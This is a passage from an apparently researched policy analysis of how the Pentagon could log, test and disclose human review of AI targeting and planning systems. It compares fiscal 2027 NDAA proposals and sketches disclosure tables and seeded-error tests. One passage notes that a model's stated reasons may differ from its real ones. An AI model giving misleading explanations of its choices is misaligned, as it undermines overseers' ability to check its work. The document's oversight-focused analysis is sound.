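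Storage space is a weak reason for not keeping the text. According to Stanley's sworn declaration, Maven used nearly two billion tokens a day on the top-secret network. At roughly four characters per token, that is about eight gigabytes a day, which would fit on an ordinary phone. Images and video take far more space, but the log could include only the frames that the agent used or the officer saw.

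Reading the log may be harder than storing it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, which found that 68 percent run for at most ten steps before a person intervenes. Someone can read a log of ten steps in an afternoon. But the Pentagon wants Agent Network to scan intelligence continuously, so investigators would need software to search its log, and perhaps another language model, which could make its own mistakes.

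### What a log leaves out

An approval log does not record how carefully an officer considered a target. An officer who approves a target nine minutes after opening the file may have spent that time reading it or talking on the phone. If the approval comes after twenty seconds, the officer may already have discussed the target for an hour. Requiring a typed reason helps only until officers start pasting in the same sentence every time.

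*Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests having reviewers record their own judgment before they see the software's recommendation. The log would then include each reviewer's independent judgment, and the command could count how often reviewers and the software disagreed. This takes longer, and it suits a question like "Is this building still a barracks?" much better than a 60-page plan. A command could reserve it for the few judgments on which a strike depends.

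The agent's side of the log has a similar weakness because it records the model's stated reasons, which may not be its actual ones. A language model produces an explanation the same way it produces any other text, so it can write that it dropped a report as unreliable when the cause was something else, perhaps the report's position in a long list.

Investigators can test an agent's stated reason. If the agent wrote that it rejected the slow plan because of the day-six deadline, they can change the deadline to day twelve, run the same version several times, and see whether it still rejects the plan. They can also rely more on the record of tool calls. If ordinary code removed every plan that arrives after day six, investigators can read that rule in the code, though there may be no such rule to find when a model decides that one report out of three hundred is unimportant.

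### Who holds the log

An officer who asks Maven a question may use several organizations' products. According to CSIS, Maven connects to language models through Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform. In November 2024, Palantir announced a partnership to bring Anthropic's Claude to classified networks through that platform. These products all run on classified Pentagon networks. The Pentagon's AI office has been responsible for overseeing Maven since March 2026.

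No single layer of the system is likely to have the whole record of a decision. The model's log could contain the input and the reply. Palantir's platform is better placed to record which model it used and which databases and tools the agent called. Maven's interface could capture what appeared on the screen and what the officer clicked. Investigators would need all three records, linked by a common reference number, to reconstruct one decision.

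A March article in Defense One (2026) describes Claude as an add-on that helps coordinate Maven's other modules and AI models and does not directly recommend targets. If that is right, a complete record of everything Claude read and wrote could still omit the most important step, in which an image-recognition model first marked a building as a target.

More suppliers will make this harder. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that in May the Pentagon went from one to eight frontier AI vendors authorized for its most highly classified networks, without a matching increase in staff or facilities for evaluating their models. Two officers using the same interface could soon get answers from different companies' models. A log that recorded which model produced each answer would show, for example, what Grok and Claude were each used for in the war with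 Iran.

The public does not know who holds these logs, how long they are kept or who may read them. The California court found that Anthropic could not see the risk scores its model recorded on Pentagon systems. OpenAI, which runs its models on cloud servers with its own filters, may see more. The Pentagon has good reason to keep the complete record itself, since the record would include target lists and intelligence sources. But the command that planned a strike should not have the only copy or be able to edit it.

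There also seems to be no published logging rule for Maven, Thunderforge or Agent Network, apart from the record-keeping clauses in bills before Congress. One may exist in an unpublished contract or in a records schedule, which sets how long an agency keeps each type of file. AI guidance from the U.S. Army (2025) requires annual training in records management, but that training does not ensure that the software creates the right records.

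### Hundreds of thousands of agents

In summer 2025, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI project each. Seven respondents said that someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Ten projects cannot represent the whole department. The division in charge of the Pentagon's responsible-AI work had filled only three of its ten positions by February 2026, so it could hardly have monitored the systems for them.

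The Pentagon's own count that month was 378 AI "use cases", according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. But after the department gave its staff a Google tool for building their own AI agents, they created more than 103,000 in less than five weeks and used them in 1.1 million sessions, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026). The Department of War later put the total on GenAI.mil at "hundreds of thousands" within the platform's first six months.

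Numbers like these are why the defense official told Defense One that governing every agent will be nearly impossible. The wording is the reporter's paraphrase, and the official was generally enthusiastic about letting people build their own agents.

The official is probably right, if governing means having a person examine each agent. The spring 2026 figures give an average of about eleven sessions per agent, far too few to calculate a meaningful override rate for most agents. But the Pentagon could count those sessions only because the platform records them. The platform could also automatically record which sources each agent opened and whether the user kept, edited or discarded the result.

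People could then concentrate on the agents whose work feeds into military decisions. An agent that reformats travel claims needs little attention. If an agent's summaries go into target files, someone should test whether the officers who read them notice planted errors, and repeat the test when the model changes.

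## What Congress has asked the Pentagon to record and report

Congress can require the Pentagon to keep records of human review and report what they show. In March 2026, in the first weeks of the war with Iran, Democratic lawmakers sent a letter asking whether AI output was "subject to human review and at what point". Officials' public statements have mostly addressed whether people review the output rather than when. Admiral Cooper's promise that people make the final decisions, for example, covers only the last step. No reply to the letter appears to be public.

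According to news reports, even the leaders of the congressional defense committees did not know how the military had used AI in Iran. Those leaders can attend classified briefings, so the need to keep secrets from the public does not explain why they didn't know.

The Pentagon can ignore a letter from members of the minority party with few consequences, but a statute is harder to ignore. Congress puts many of its instructions to the Pentagon into one annual bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. The fiscal 2026 act is law, and both chambers have drafted fiscal 2027 bills with much more about human control of AI.

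### What the law already requires

The fiscal 2026 act requires the Pentagon to develop a standardized framework for assessing the AI models it uses now, along with guidelines for buying new ones, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. Section 1533 assigns assessment work to a cross-functional team of staff from several offices. Americans for Responsible Innovation predicts in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* that the team will provide "essential institutional guardrails", but the group helped keep the section in the final act and so has reason to favor it.

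The framework covers models as well as weapons, so it should apply to the language models inside Maven and Thunderforge. That could fill the gap in the Pentagon's testing manual, whose 2024 text leaves out generative AI. Assessing a model shows how often it misreads a report, but the team would also have to test planners to learn how often they notice the mistake.

Intelligence agencies have a separate duty under Section 6602, which is described in Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions*. Their heads must "track and evaluate performance" of the AI they buy or build, including its safety, accountability and lawfulness. This applies to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which sends out some products without any analyst's involvement. If Congress asks, its director should therefore be able to say how often those products are wrong.

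Congress has asked for more information about autonomous weapons. In addition to giving Congress the 30-day notice of changes to Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon must report to it every year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, as the fiscal 2025 act requires. That report would not normally cover software that ranks targets for an officer, because the software doesn't fire anything.

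### The House text and planning software

The House Armed Services Committee tried to bring such software under the directive. Section 1524 of its fiscal 2027 bill, a provision from Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, would require the Pentagon to extend the directive beyond weapons. The directive would also cover AI systems "intended to support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" associated with the use of force, according to text quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine. The committee's examples were operational planning, target development, weaponeering (matching weapons to targets) and engagement recommendation.

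Thunderforge and Agent Network fit this description closely, and so does Maven when staff use it for targeting. The word "materially" probably doesn't create much of a loophole, since a system also qualifies if its purpose is merely to "support" such a decision.

The words "intended to" could leave out more. Marines who tried generative AI in the Pacific used it to summarize foreign news. If one of those summaries had ended up in a target file, it would have influenced a decision about force, even though nobody intended the software for that. The Pentagon could likewise argue that a general-purpose chatbot on GenAI.mil isn't intended for such decisions. A tool that only plans fuel deliveries might also be left out, depending on how loosely the Pentagon reads "associated with".

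According to Just Security, the updated policy would have to include requirements on human responsibility, human intervention, testing, training, auditability and traceability. It would also have to categorize AI systems and clarify the permitted uses of each category. The Pentagon would write the policy itself. It could require a planning tool to log every discarded course of action, or it could just extend "appropriate levels of human judgment" to planners and leave the rest to each command. Congress would learn about the new policy through the existing 30-day notice, which would not include any logs.

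Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons* says the House draft "failed to adopt policies to strengthen human oversight" of autonomous weapons. The House text is indeed less prescriptive than the Senate's, but its coverage of planning software, which the military uses every day, is clearer.

Another Jacobs provision, section 1502, would create a program for reporting incidents and vulnerabilities in the Pentagon's AI systems, with the aim of reducing weaknesses in the software. If an officer approved a bad plan without reading it, that might not count as an incident, because the weakness would be in the officer's review rather than the software.

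### The Senate text and its records

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version on June 10. The committee was trying to regulate this technology for the first time, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). Section 1647 covers autonomous weapons and military AI used in targeting, and would require that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force".

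This phrase has a definition, unlike "appropriate levels". Just Security reports that it requires a person to be able to "supervise, intervene in, or terminate the use of force by the system", ensure that it complies with the law, and understand the context in which it operates. Testers could check some of this, for example by pressing the stop control during an exercise to see whether the system stops. But someone who only watches the system and can stop it would meet the first requirement, so the definition allows a human on the loop.

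The definition also suits weapons better than planning tools. A program that drafts courses of action does not use force, so a planner has no "use of force by the system" to terminate. The commander resupplying the island garrison could have stopped the convoy at any time but might still not have known about the safer plan the agent had discarded.

The committee's record-keeping rule could help more. According to the Arms Control Association, covered systems would have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection and give the people controlling them adequate monitoring data. How much the records would capture depends on whether "selection" is read broadly or narrowly, an ambiguity that also appears in the Agent Network denial. On the narrow reading, the system would not have to record the candidate targets it discarded.

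Section 1647 would also require the Pentagon to sort these systems into two tiers according to the level of human judgment needed to reduce risks to its own personnel and to civilians. Officials would have to decide what "appropriate" means for each system. A committee that saw the list could ask why Maven was in one tier and not the other. The bill would also require the Pentagon to train personnel to question, override or disengage an AI system's output.

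The committee would have the Pentagon set up a repository for system failures, unintended behavior and near misses. This could contain some of the best evidence about human review, if units reported as a near miss each serious error that an officer caught. They might not, since catching errors is an officer's ordinary job and reporting them takes time. The repository could also miss the most damaging cases, since software that correctly displays outdated intelligence has not failed. Software may have done this before the Minab strike. Just Security similarly criticizes the senators' bills because few of them specifically require monitoring of civilian harm or overreliance on AI.

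The Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation would have to make sure that covered systems work as expected in realistic conditions. The Pentagon has asked Congress to cut that office's budget by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. If Congress approved both the requirement and the cut, the office would have to test far more software with much less money.

Section 1653 would require regulations that keep every use of force under a clear and accountable human chain of command. These regulations would help establish who is responsible for a mistaken strike, but they would not prevent one.

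### What the senators' own bills would add

The committee built its text largely from one bill and took substantial parts of a second. It left out or weakened ideas from several others.

Its main source was the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, which Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, both Democrats, introduced on June 8. Their policy statement commits the department to "maximize uses of autonomy and artificial intelligence capabilities to the extent practicable", while providing "continuous and rigorous human oversight". The phrase "to the extent practicable", which usually weakens a safeguard, here limits the use of AI and not the duty of oversight.

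The Coons-Reed bill also has a larger exception. Just Security reports that some systems could skip legal and review requirements, including weapons that people continuously supervise and that the defense secretary finds "safer and more reliable" than the alternatives. The secretary would have to notify Congress, which could object, but Congress would have to judge these systems without the reviews they had skipped.

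The phrase "ultimate human responsibility" comes from Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat. His *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* defines it "with respect to a weapon system", so the bill doesn't cover most planning software. For the systems it does cover, the bill has the most useful list of records: target data, decision logic and the operator's actions. The Arms Control Association's account of the committee text mentions the first two but not the operator's actions. If the committee did drop them, investigators could learn why the software recommended striking a building but not whether anyone opened the file before approving the strike.

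The *HALO Act* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, comes closer to covering planning. Its safety requirements apply to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems that "create, generate, prioritize, recommend, or engage targets or courses of action". Drone software that recommends a course of action would qualify, but a planning tool at a headquarters probably would not.

For the systems it covers, the bill would require a designated commander for each engagement or class of engagements, a separation in the system between human and machine actions, and tests with a realistic number of civilians present. Gizmodo's *Democrats Want a Military AI Restriction Law Following Anthropic's Pentagon Fallout* adds that the military would have to keep detailed records of how it made decisions and selected targets, and that the bill protects whistleblowers. This protection could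 matter more than additional records, because whistleblowers may know things that no system recorded. In Minab, for example, someone reportedly warned that the intelligence was old.

The *SAM AI Bill* (2026), short for Secure and Accountable Military AI, would regulate AI through contracts rather than by type of weapon. Introduced by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, it defines a covered contract as almost any agreement to develop, host, integrate or provide an AI model or system for the Pentagon. That would include companies that make planning and intelligence software as well as those that build drones. The bill would require documentation and audits for high-consequence uses of AI, and additional human review of uncertain or anomalous outputs.

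Sending doubtful outputs to a person is sensible, but it depends on the software detecting which outputs are doubtful. An agent working from an outdated database entry may not detect the error. Gillibrand would also let the Pentagon delay telling Congress about some high-consequence capabilities if immediate disclosure could endanger national security. During a war, the Pentagon could argue that this exception covers most of them.

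The *AI Guardrails Act* (2026), from Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, relies mainly on bans. In a summary of the bill, her office argues that militaries must set out which decisions stay under human control "regardless of the merits of AI-enabled decision-making". The bill would ban AI from launching nuclear weapons, from certain domestic surveillance, and from using lethal force without appropriate human judgment. The defense secretary could waive the lethal-force ban in "extraordinary circumstances", but only after the system's error rate was shown to be no higher than a trained human operator's.

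The Senate committee adopted the same three bans but removed the waiver. This strengthens the ban on lethal force, although the ban still depends on the word "appropriate". It may also remove the condition that would have required the Pentagon to compare a weapon's errors with a person's, one of the few measurements these bills specify.

Kelly also wrote a bill with Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, about the people who use the software. Their Warfighter AI Readiness and Preparedness Act would require the Pentagon to assess how AI affects human performance, find the roles in which this matters most, and determine when AI improves or degrades people's abilities. It would not require the Pentagon to log targeting decisions. But a good study of this kind could establish whether officers who use Maven every day get better or worse at noticing its mistakes, which a log of their approvals could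 not show by itself.

### Checking a target without AI

In mid-July, Jacobs joined Representatives Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, and Tom Barrett, a Michigan Republican, in sponsoring the *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026*. The bill would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). No other proposal here specifies a check as concretely.

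The rule would stop an officer from confirming one model's answer by asking another model. It would not guarantee an independent check, because an officer could comply by looking up the same outdated database entry the software had used. A recent photograph would be a better source if a person interpreted it. Most military imagery now passes through software at some stage, so the Pentagon would have to decide how much processing makes a photograph an AI source.

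The bill's general requirement is looser. Axios quotes it as requiring "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for any intentionally lethal use of an autonomous or AI-enabled weapon. Oversight alone, the weakest of the three, would be enough.

It is unclear how far the bill reaches beyond weapons. Its text covers any use of force "involving an autonomous weapons system or artificial intelligence-enabled system", which could include a strike that officers planned with Maven, but the section's heading refers only to weapons. The text would also require procedures to identify each responsible commander or operator, with exceptions in a separate subsection. If the Pentagon applied those procedures to strikes planned with Maven, an investigator could at least find out whom to question.

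Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, proposed an amendment calling for a report on how the military used AI in Iran. Most of the other proposals concern future systems and wars, but this report could answer the March letter's question about strikes that have already happened. The Pentagon could only report what it had recorded or what people remembered. It is unclear whether the House adopted the amendment.

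### Who would see the records

The table compares the main proposals but omits Ansari's one-time report and the Kelly-Cotton study. Where the fourth column lists only the Pentagon, the proposal's known terms require the Pentagon to keep or produce the information but do not show that Congress would receive it.

| Proposal | Planning and intelligence software? | What it would put on record | Who would receive it | Main weakness |
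|---|---|---|---|---|
| House bill, section 1524 | Yes, if "intended to" support decisions about force | Whatever the new policy makes auditable and traceable | Defense committees, for the policy change only | The Pentagon writes the rules |
| House bill, section 1502 | Yes | Incidents and vulnerabilities | Pentagon | Focus on faults in the software |
| Senate bill, section 1647 | AI used in targeting; other planning doubtful | Target selection data and logic; failures and near misses | Pentagon | "Selection" may be narrow |
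| Coons-Reed | AI capabilities as well as weapons | Reviews, test results and incidents | Congress, in part | Exemption for "safer and more reliable" weapons |
| Kelly | Mostly weapons | Target data, decision logic and operator actions | Pentagon | Leaves out most planning |
| Schiff | Only within weapon systems | How people made decisions and selected targets | Congress, in part | "Weapon system" |
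| Gillibrand | Yes, through contracts | Documentation and audits of high-consequence uses | Congress, sometimes late | Delay for national security |
| Slotkin | Mostly weapons | Error rates, if the secretary seeks a waiver | Pentagon | Ban depends on "appropriate" judgment |
| Beyer, Barrett and Jacobs | Possibly, when used for a strike | Responsible commander or operator | Pentagon | "Oversight" alone is enough |

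Schiff's bill would send information to an unusually wide set of committees, since its definitions name the House intelligence and judiciary committees as well as the armed services committee. Members of the intelligence committee would be better placed to ask how a model had weighed its sources. None of the proposals clearly requires disclosure to the public, so even under the strongest, people outside government would depend on what members of Congress chose to reveal or persuaded the Pentagon to declassify.

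The proposals also do little about speed. Just Security reports that Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, counted 17,000 US and Israeli targets in Iran over 40 days, and it finds that none of the legislation deals with the consequences of that pace. Even if a system logged every target perfectly, the committees would need to know the number of both targets and reviewers to see whether each reviewer had more targets to check.

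### The case for flexibility

The Pentagon mainly worries that Congress will write rules that stop it from using AI when it needs to. A senior defense official told Reuters that overly strict limits on AI contracts could "threaten military missions", according to the radio station WCBM. The official wanted flexible access to AI to keep up with China, Russia and rapid changes in drone warfare.

Bill Bender, a retired lieutenant general and former chief information officer of the Air Force, accepts part of this argument. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the use of AI in mission and target planning "begs for legislative oversight, at a minimum". But he warned that unnecessary constraints would lead to missed opportunities, and expected the hard part to be loosening restrictions quickly enough as the technology improves. His concern is reasonable, because Congress passes one defense act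 a year while the Pentagon wants new models within 30 days of their release. A rule that suits today's models could be out of date before Congress can amend it.

Flexibility is a strong argument against rules that make an officer wait, such as a non-AI check on each missile approaching a ship, but a much weaker one against keeping records, because software can write a log while it works without delaying anyone. Bender's concern is also a reason to keep records, because Congress could not tell when to relax a restriction without evidence of how often the tools fail and how often people catch the failures.

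Reporting has drawbacks. Staff have to compile the reports, an enemy who obtained the incident repository would learn where Maven makes mistakes, and officers may write less candidly if they expect a congressional committee to read their reasons. The Pentagon can limit the first two problems by automating the collection and classifying the results. The third is harder to avoid, though a committee that received totals and a few sample cases would not need every officer's notes.

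### Where the fiscal 2027 act stands

The Senate committee reported its bill on June 15. On July 14 a motion to begin debate received 50 of the 60 votes it needed, with 46 against, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The House passed its own bill on July 22 by 216 votes to 212. Most Democrats in both chambers opposed the legislation because of the war in Iran, Lee (2026) reported in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, and the AI provisions were not the main obstacle in either. The House had also arranged to attach a disputed voter-identification measure before sending its bill to the Senate.

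The two texts were still at different stages in the fall. On October 15, Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*, compared a bill passed by the full House with one that had only cleared the Senate committee. A week later, the Center for American Progress urged lawmakers to include robust safeguards in the act, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. On November 12, Ioanes (2026) reported in *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill* that Democrats were trying to remove a measure on weapons technology cooperation with Israel. The act was apparently still pending on November 17, when Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, called for a bill that would not harm the AI chip industry.

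No final text appears to be public as of December 5, 2026, so the fiscal 2027 provisions described here can't yet be treated as law. Leaders of the two chambers normally negotiate a compromise, which both chambers then vote on in December or January. They could combine the House's coverage of planning software with the Senate's more detailed duties, which would reach further than either bill alone. They could also keep the Senate's record-keeping requirements for weapons and drop the House's language on planning. If the chambers don't pass a compromise before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, both bills will lapse and the next Congress will have to start again.

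## Disclosures that would make the claims checkable

The Pentagon could make its claims about human control testable without waiting for Congress. It could write a short disclosure statement for each system that covers each kind of decision separately, and publish the parts that would not help an enemy. Much of the information probably already exists in software settings, duty rosters and logs.

### One sentence from the Agent Network release, rewritten

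The Department of War wrote that Agent Network "ensures commanders remain in charge of every decision". A checkable version might read as follows, with invented placeholders in italics.

> Between *January and March 2027*, *the chief of targeting or a named deputy* opened the intelligence behind each *target nomination* before Agent Network sent it to a commander. During that period, those reviewers caught at least *80 percent* of the errors planted by *a test team from outside the project*.

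An inspector could disprove the first half of the claim by finding one log entry for a nomination that reached a commander unopened. The second half is needed because an officer can open a file without reading it. If reviewers caught only 30 of 50 planted errors, the claim would be false, no matter how long they had kept the files open.

The new sentence is a much narrower claim than the original. It covers one step and omits which reports the agents discarded and how they ranked the targets. A press officer might dislike how narrow it is, but the Pentagon could publish a similar sentence about ranking, or say that nobody reviews the ranking. Having no reviewer would be reasonable for some steps, such as collecting weather reports.

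### The ten fields of a disclosure statement

The table fills in a complete statement for the same imaginary system over the same three months.

| Field | Example entry (all invented) | Finding that would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Sending a target nomination to the commander; nobody reviews the agents' choice of sources | Nominations also reach the commander by a second route that has no review |
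| Responsible role | Chief of targeting, or a deputy named in writing | Approvals from a shared login or from someone not on the list |
| Default if nobody acts | The nomination expires | An unopened nomination went forward |
| Volume and time per review | 2,400 nominations; 30 reviewers; median of 14 minutes; 5 percent took under a minute | Time stamps give a shorter median, or the duty roster lists fewer reviewers |
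| Evidence shown | Newest image and its date, any warnings on file, sources the agents could not open | A saved copy of the screen lacks a warning that was on file |
| Override rate and seeded-error result | 6 percent overridden; 43 of 50 planted errors caught; 2 of 50 sound items wrongly rejected | A repeat test with new errors gives a much lower catch rate |
| Log contents and retention | Sources, discarded items, screens and each person's actions, kept for ten years | Inspectors cannot reconstruct a nomination picked at random |
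| Independent tester | A test command with no part in the project | The tester answers to the project's leader, or the vendor wrote the test items |
| Incidents | 11 errors found after approval, 2 of them after a strike | A strike assessment describes an error missing from the count |
| Retesting after an update | Full retest before a new model version goes into use | The log shows a version that has no test result |

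An average would be misleading in the time field. If officers approve 90 targets in one minute each and spend an hour on each of ten others, the average is almost seven minutes, but the median, or middle review time, is one minute. The share of very short reviews would also be useful, because officers are likely to miss mistakes in them.

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement, with waivers for commanders and an exclusion for urgent defense. Inspectors could easily check compliance using time stamps. The rule might stop an operator from approving by reflex, but nobody can open an intelligence file and compare dates in five seconds. A planned strike would need a much longer minimum or a different kind of check.

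The seeded-error field has to give the number of planted errors as well as the percentage caught, because a percentage based on only ten errors is a very rough estimate. Catching 9 of 10 errors and catching 45 of 50 both give a score of 90 percent, but at 95 percent confidence the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 55 percent to almost 100 percent in the first case, and from about 78 to 97 percent in the second.

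The retention period for logs should outlast any likely investigation. The Pentagon had not released its findings on the February strike in Minab when O'Connor's article appeared on November 26. If a command deleted its logs after 90 days, an investigator who asked for them later would have to rely on people's memories.

An independent tester can be hard to find. The White House's 2024 rules for national security AI, discussed below, called for an evaluation by someone not directly involved in developing the system, and suggested an agency's chief AI officer. At the Pentagon, that officer heads the office that leads Agent Network, and so would be evaluating their own office's project. The tester also needs access to the data. In *The Business of Military AI*, a Brennan Center for Justice study, Toh and Ayoub (2026) question whether even the Pentagon can get the data it needs to monitor systems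 that vendors own. A contract for a planning tool would have to guarantee the tester's access from the start.

The last field matters more for language models than for most military equipment. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Testing Shows Progress on Key Air Force Missiles and Bombs* reports that the Pentagon's operational test office took the 30,000-pound bunker-busting bomb off its oversight list after finding that it worked as intended in combat. That may be sensible for a bomb whose design is settled, but Kane and Chaudhry argue that generative models change too often for a "test now, deploy forever" approach. A statement about human review should therefore expire when the model changes, even if the reviewers stay the same, because they may have learned to look for the old model's mistakes.

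### Who should see what

The public doesn't need every figure in the statement, and some would be dangerous to publish. The defense committees can receive classified reports but don't have the staff to read millions of log entries. Inspectors and operational testers can work with the logs directly. The next table divides the fields among these three audiences.

| Field | Public | Congressional committees, in classified form | Inspectors and testers |
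|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Full list, including steps with no reviewer | Any temporary exceptions | Software settings |
| Responsible role | Job titles | Units and numbers of people | Names and written delegations |
| Default if nobody acts | In full | Any emergency changes | Software settings |
| Volume and time | Yearly ranges across commands, published late | Quarterly figures for each command | Time stamps and duty rosters |
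| Evidence shown | Types of evidence | Sample screens | Every saved screen |
| Override rate and seeded errors | Whether reviewers met a stated minimum | Rates for each type of error | Test items and individual results |
| Log and retention | Who holds it, and for how long | Gaps and deletions | The log |
| Tester | Organization and date | Full report | Raw data |
| Incidents | Yearly total | Summaries of serious cases | Case files |
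| Retesting | Whether every version in use has passed | Results by version | Test records |

The military can publish most of the information in the first three rows because it describes rules. An enemy gains very little from learning that a chief of targeting has to open a file. Figures on how well people follow the rules, and the kinds of error people tend to miss, are more sensitive.

This arrangement relies on the committees and inspectors to vouch for what the public can't see. If a committee is told that the catch rate is 40 percent and does nothing, outsiders might never know. Publishing a minimum catch rate reduces that risk, because the Pentagon would have to lie, lower the minimum publicly, or announce that its reviewers had missed it.

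### Inventories, and the Pentagon's exemption

Most civilian agencies already publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses. The 2024 inventories listed more than 1,700 uses, which gave reporters and researchers something specific to ask about. Federal auditors reported in 2023 that most of the inventories they examined had missing or inaccurate information. Entries normally describe what a system is for but rarely include how often people reject its output.

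The Pentagon doesn't have to publish even that much. Its AI office, the CDAO, explained in its *Statement on DoD's Compliance with M-24-10 and Transparency of AI Use* (2024) that the Advancing American AI Act exempts the department from the inventory requirement. The office said it remained "committed to transparency" and was keeping a similar inventory internally. The exemption covers the whole department, including any software whose existence is public.

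Toh and Ayoub describe the military's AI inventories as secret, and cite reporting that unclassified spending covered more than 800 projects as of 2023. The Pentagon counted 378 "use cases" in February 2026. The two numbers may measure different things, or the department may have dropped or merged projects. Without the lists, outsiders can't find out why the numbers differ or whether Agent Network appears as one use case, as several, or not at all.

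### The 2024 framework and its repeal

The most relevant federal precedent is the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*, which the Biden White House issued in October 2024. Directive 3000.09 is limited to weapons, but the framework applied to "high-impact" uses of AI more broadly, including any in which the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision that could create significant risks to safety or human rights. A tool that recommended targets to a headquarters could have qualified as high-impact.

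One of its prohibitions barred agencies from removing a human "in the loop" from actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The wording was unusually careful. It named the decision and the person who makes it, and the word "informing" extended the rule to some of the earlier steps that most Pentagon claims leave out. Another rule barred agencies from issuing intelligence reports based solely on AI output unless they warned the reader.

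Before using a high-impact system, an agency had to test it in a realistic setting, train its operators on how it was likely to fail, and develop ways to reduce automation bias. It also had to send an inventory of these systems to the president's national security adviser every year. A chief AI officer could waive a requirement for up to a year at a time, but the Pentagon then had to publish the total number of waivers and how many were still active. Those figures could have shown the public whether exceptions were becoming routine, without identifying any system.

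Oversight officials also had to write a report at least once a year. It was to be unclassified as far as practicable, with a classified annex where necessary, and public as far as secrecy allowed. The disclosure statement could use the same arrangement. But the framework did not require review times, override rates or seeded-error tests, so an agency could have complied fully and still been unable to support a claim that its commanders were in charge of every decision.

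President Trump's June 2026 memorandum repealed the framework's parent document "and associated guidance", in the White House's words. The ordinary reading of that phrase includes the framework, which had been in place for about 19 months. The memorandum called for a replacement policy with "implementation and reporting requirements" by early September, and standard methods for testing national security AI about a month later. No replacement policy appears to be public. A seeded-error test could fit well among the testing methods, but the memorandum requires publishing them only "where appropriate".

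### Test reports that publish failures

The annual reports of the Pentagon's operational test office show that the department can publish bad news about its own equipment. Congress set up the office in 1983, and it tells lawmakers each year how major systems perform in realistic tests. According to FlightGlobal, its latest report calls a new Navy radar jammer "currently not suitable for supporting operational missions", mainly because of doubts about its reliability. The report also discloses that only one of three test firings of a new anti-radar missile succeeded.

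DOT&E keeps more sensitive material in separate documents. Its public summary on missile defense, for example, describes in general terms what the system can track and intercept, and refers to a classified assessment for details and recommendations. Agent Network could also have a public summary and a classified assessment.

So far the office has published little that would help check the claims about the AI systems discussed here. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists neither Maven nor Agent Network among its joint or Army programs, though Agent Network launched after the period the report covers. In the introduction, the acting director promises to study the workload, fatigue and frustration of people who use complex software, and writes that surveys are "often the only means" of doing so. That is fair for frustration, but a survey is a poor way to find out whether officers notice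 a model's errors, since people don't know which errors they missed.

The office has also lost most of its staff. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered a cut from 126 authorized civilian positions to 30 and ended its contractor support within a week, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). As of February 2026 it was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 programs on a fast-track route for new equipment. Its staff warned that the services could use such routes to avoid legally required tests.

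GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the reorganization streamlined some processes but left the remaining staff with more work than they could handle and without the expertise to oversee some programs. In an August letter to Hegseth, published by Senator Warren's office (2026), lawmakers quoted GAO's warning that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls". The testing office had 173 programs on its oversight list in 2025, before anyone asked it to test how officers review AI agents' work.

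GAO asked Congress whether the law should explicitly require the office to oversee fast-track and classified programs, and whether the office needs more secure workspace to do so. Both questions matter for Agent Network, which reads classified intelligence and is supposed to reach commanders quickly. If the office can't take on the work, one of the services' test commands could, as long as it did not report to the project's leaders.

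### Near misses in aviation

Test reports cover planned trials, but many mistakes come to light only because somebody admits them. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others in US aviation have reported errors and near misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) funds the system, but NASA runs it and has no power to punish pilots. NASA removes the names and puts reports in a public database. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days.

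The system has collected more than two million reports, and NASA uses them to alert the authorities to hazards such as a confusing runway marking. The reports are much less useful for measuring how common a hazard is, because reporting is voluntary. A rise in reports about one airport could mean that it has become more dangerous or that its pilots have become more conscientious about reporting.

The Senate's proposed repository for AI failures and near misses could borrow the aviation program's protection for people who report. An analyst who nearly approved a target on the basis of an old photograph has little reason to tell the commander who writes their performance review, but might tell an outside body that removed names and could not punish anyone. The military version would have to be classified, with a yearly public summary. Any waiver of punishment should exclude strikes that harmed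 civilians, much as the aviation program excludes accidents and crimes.

Because reporting is voluntary, the incident total in a disclosure statement can't be used to rate commands. A command that reports no incidents may be careful, or it may not be reporting the incidents it has. Inspectors could find out which by comparing its reports with logs and strike assessments.

### What an adversary could learn

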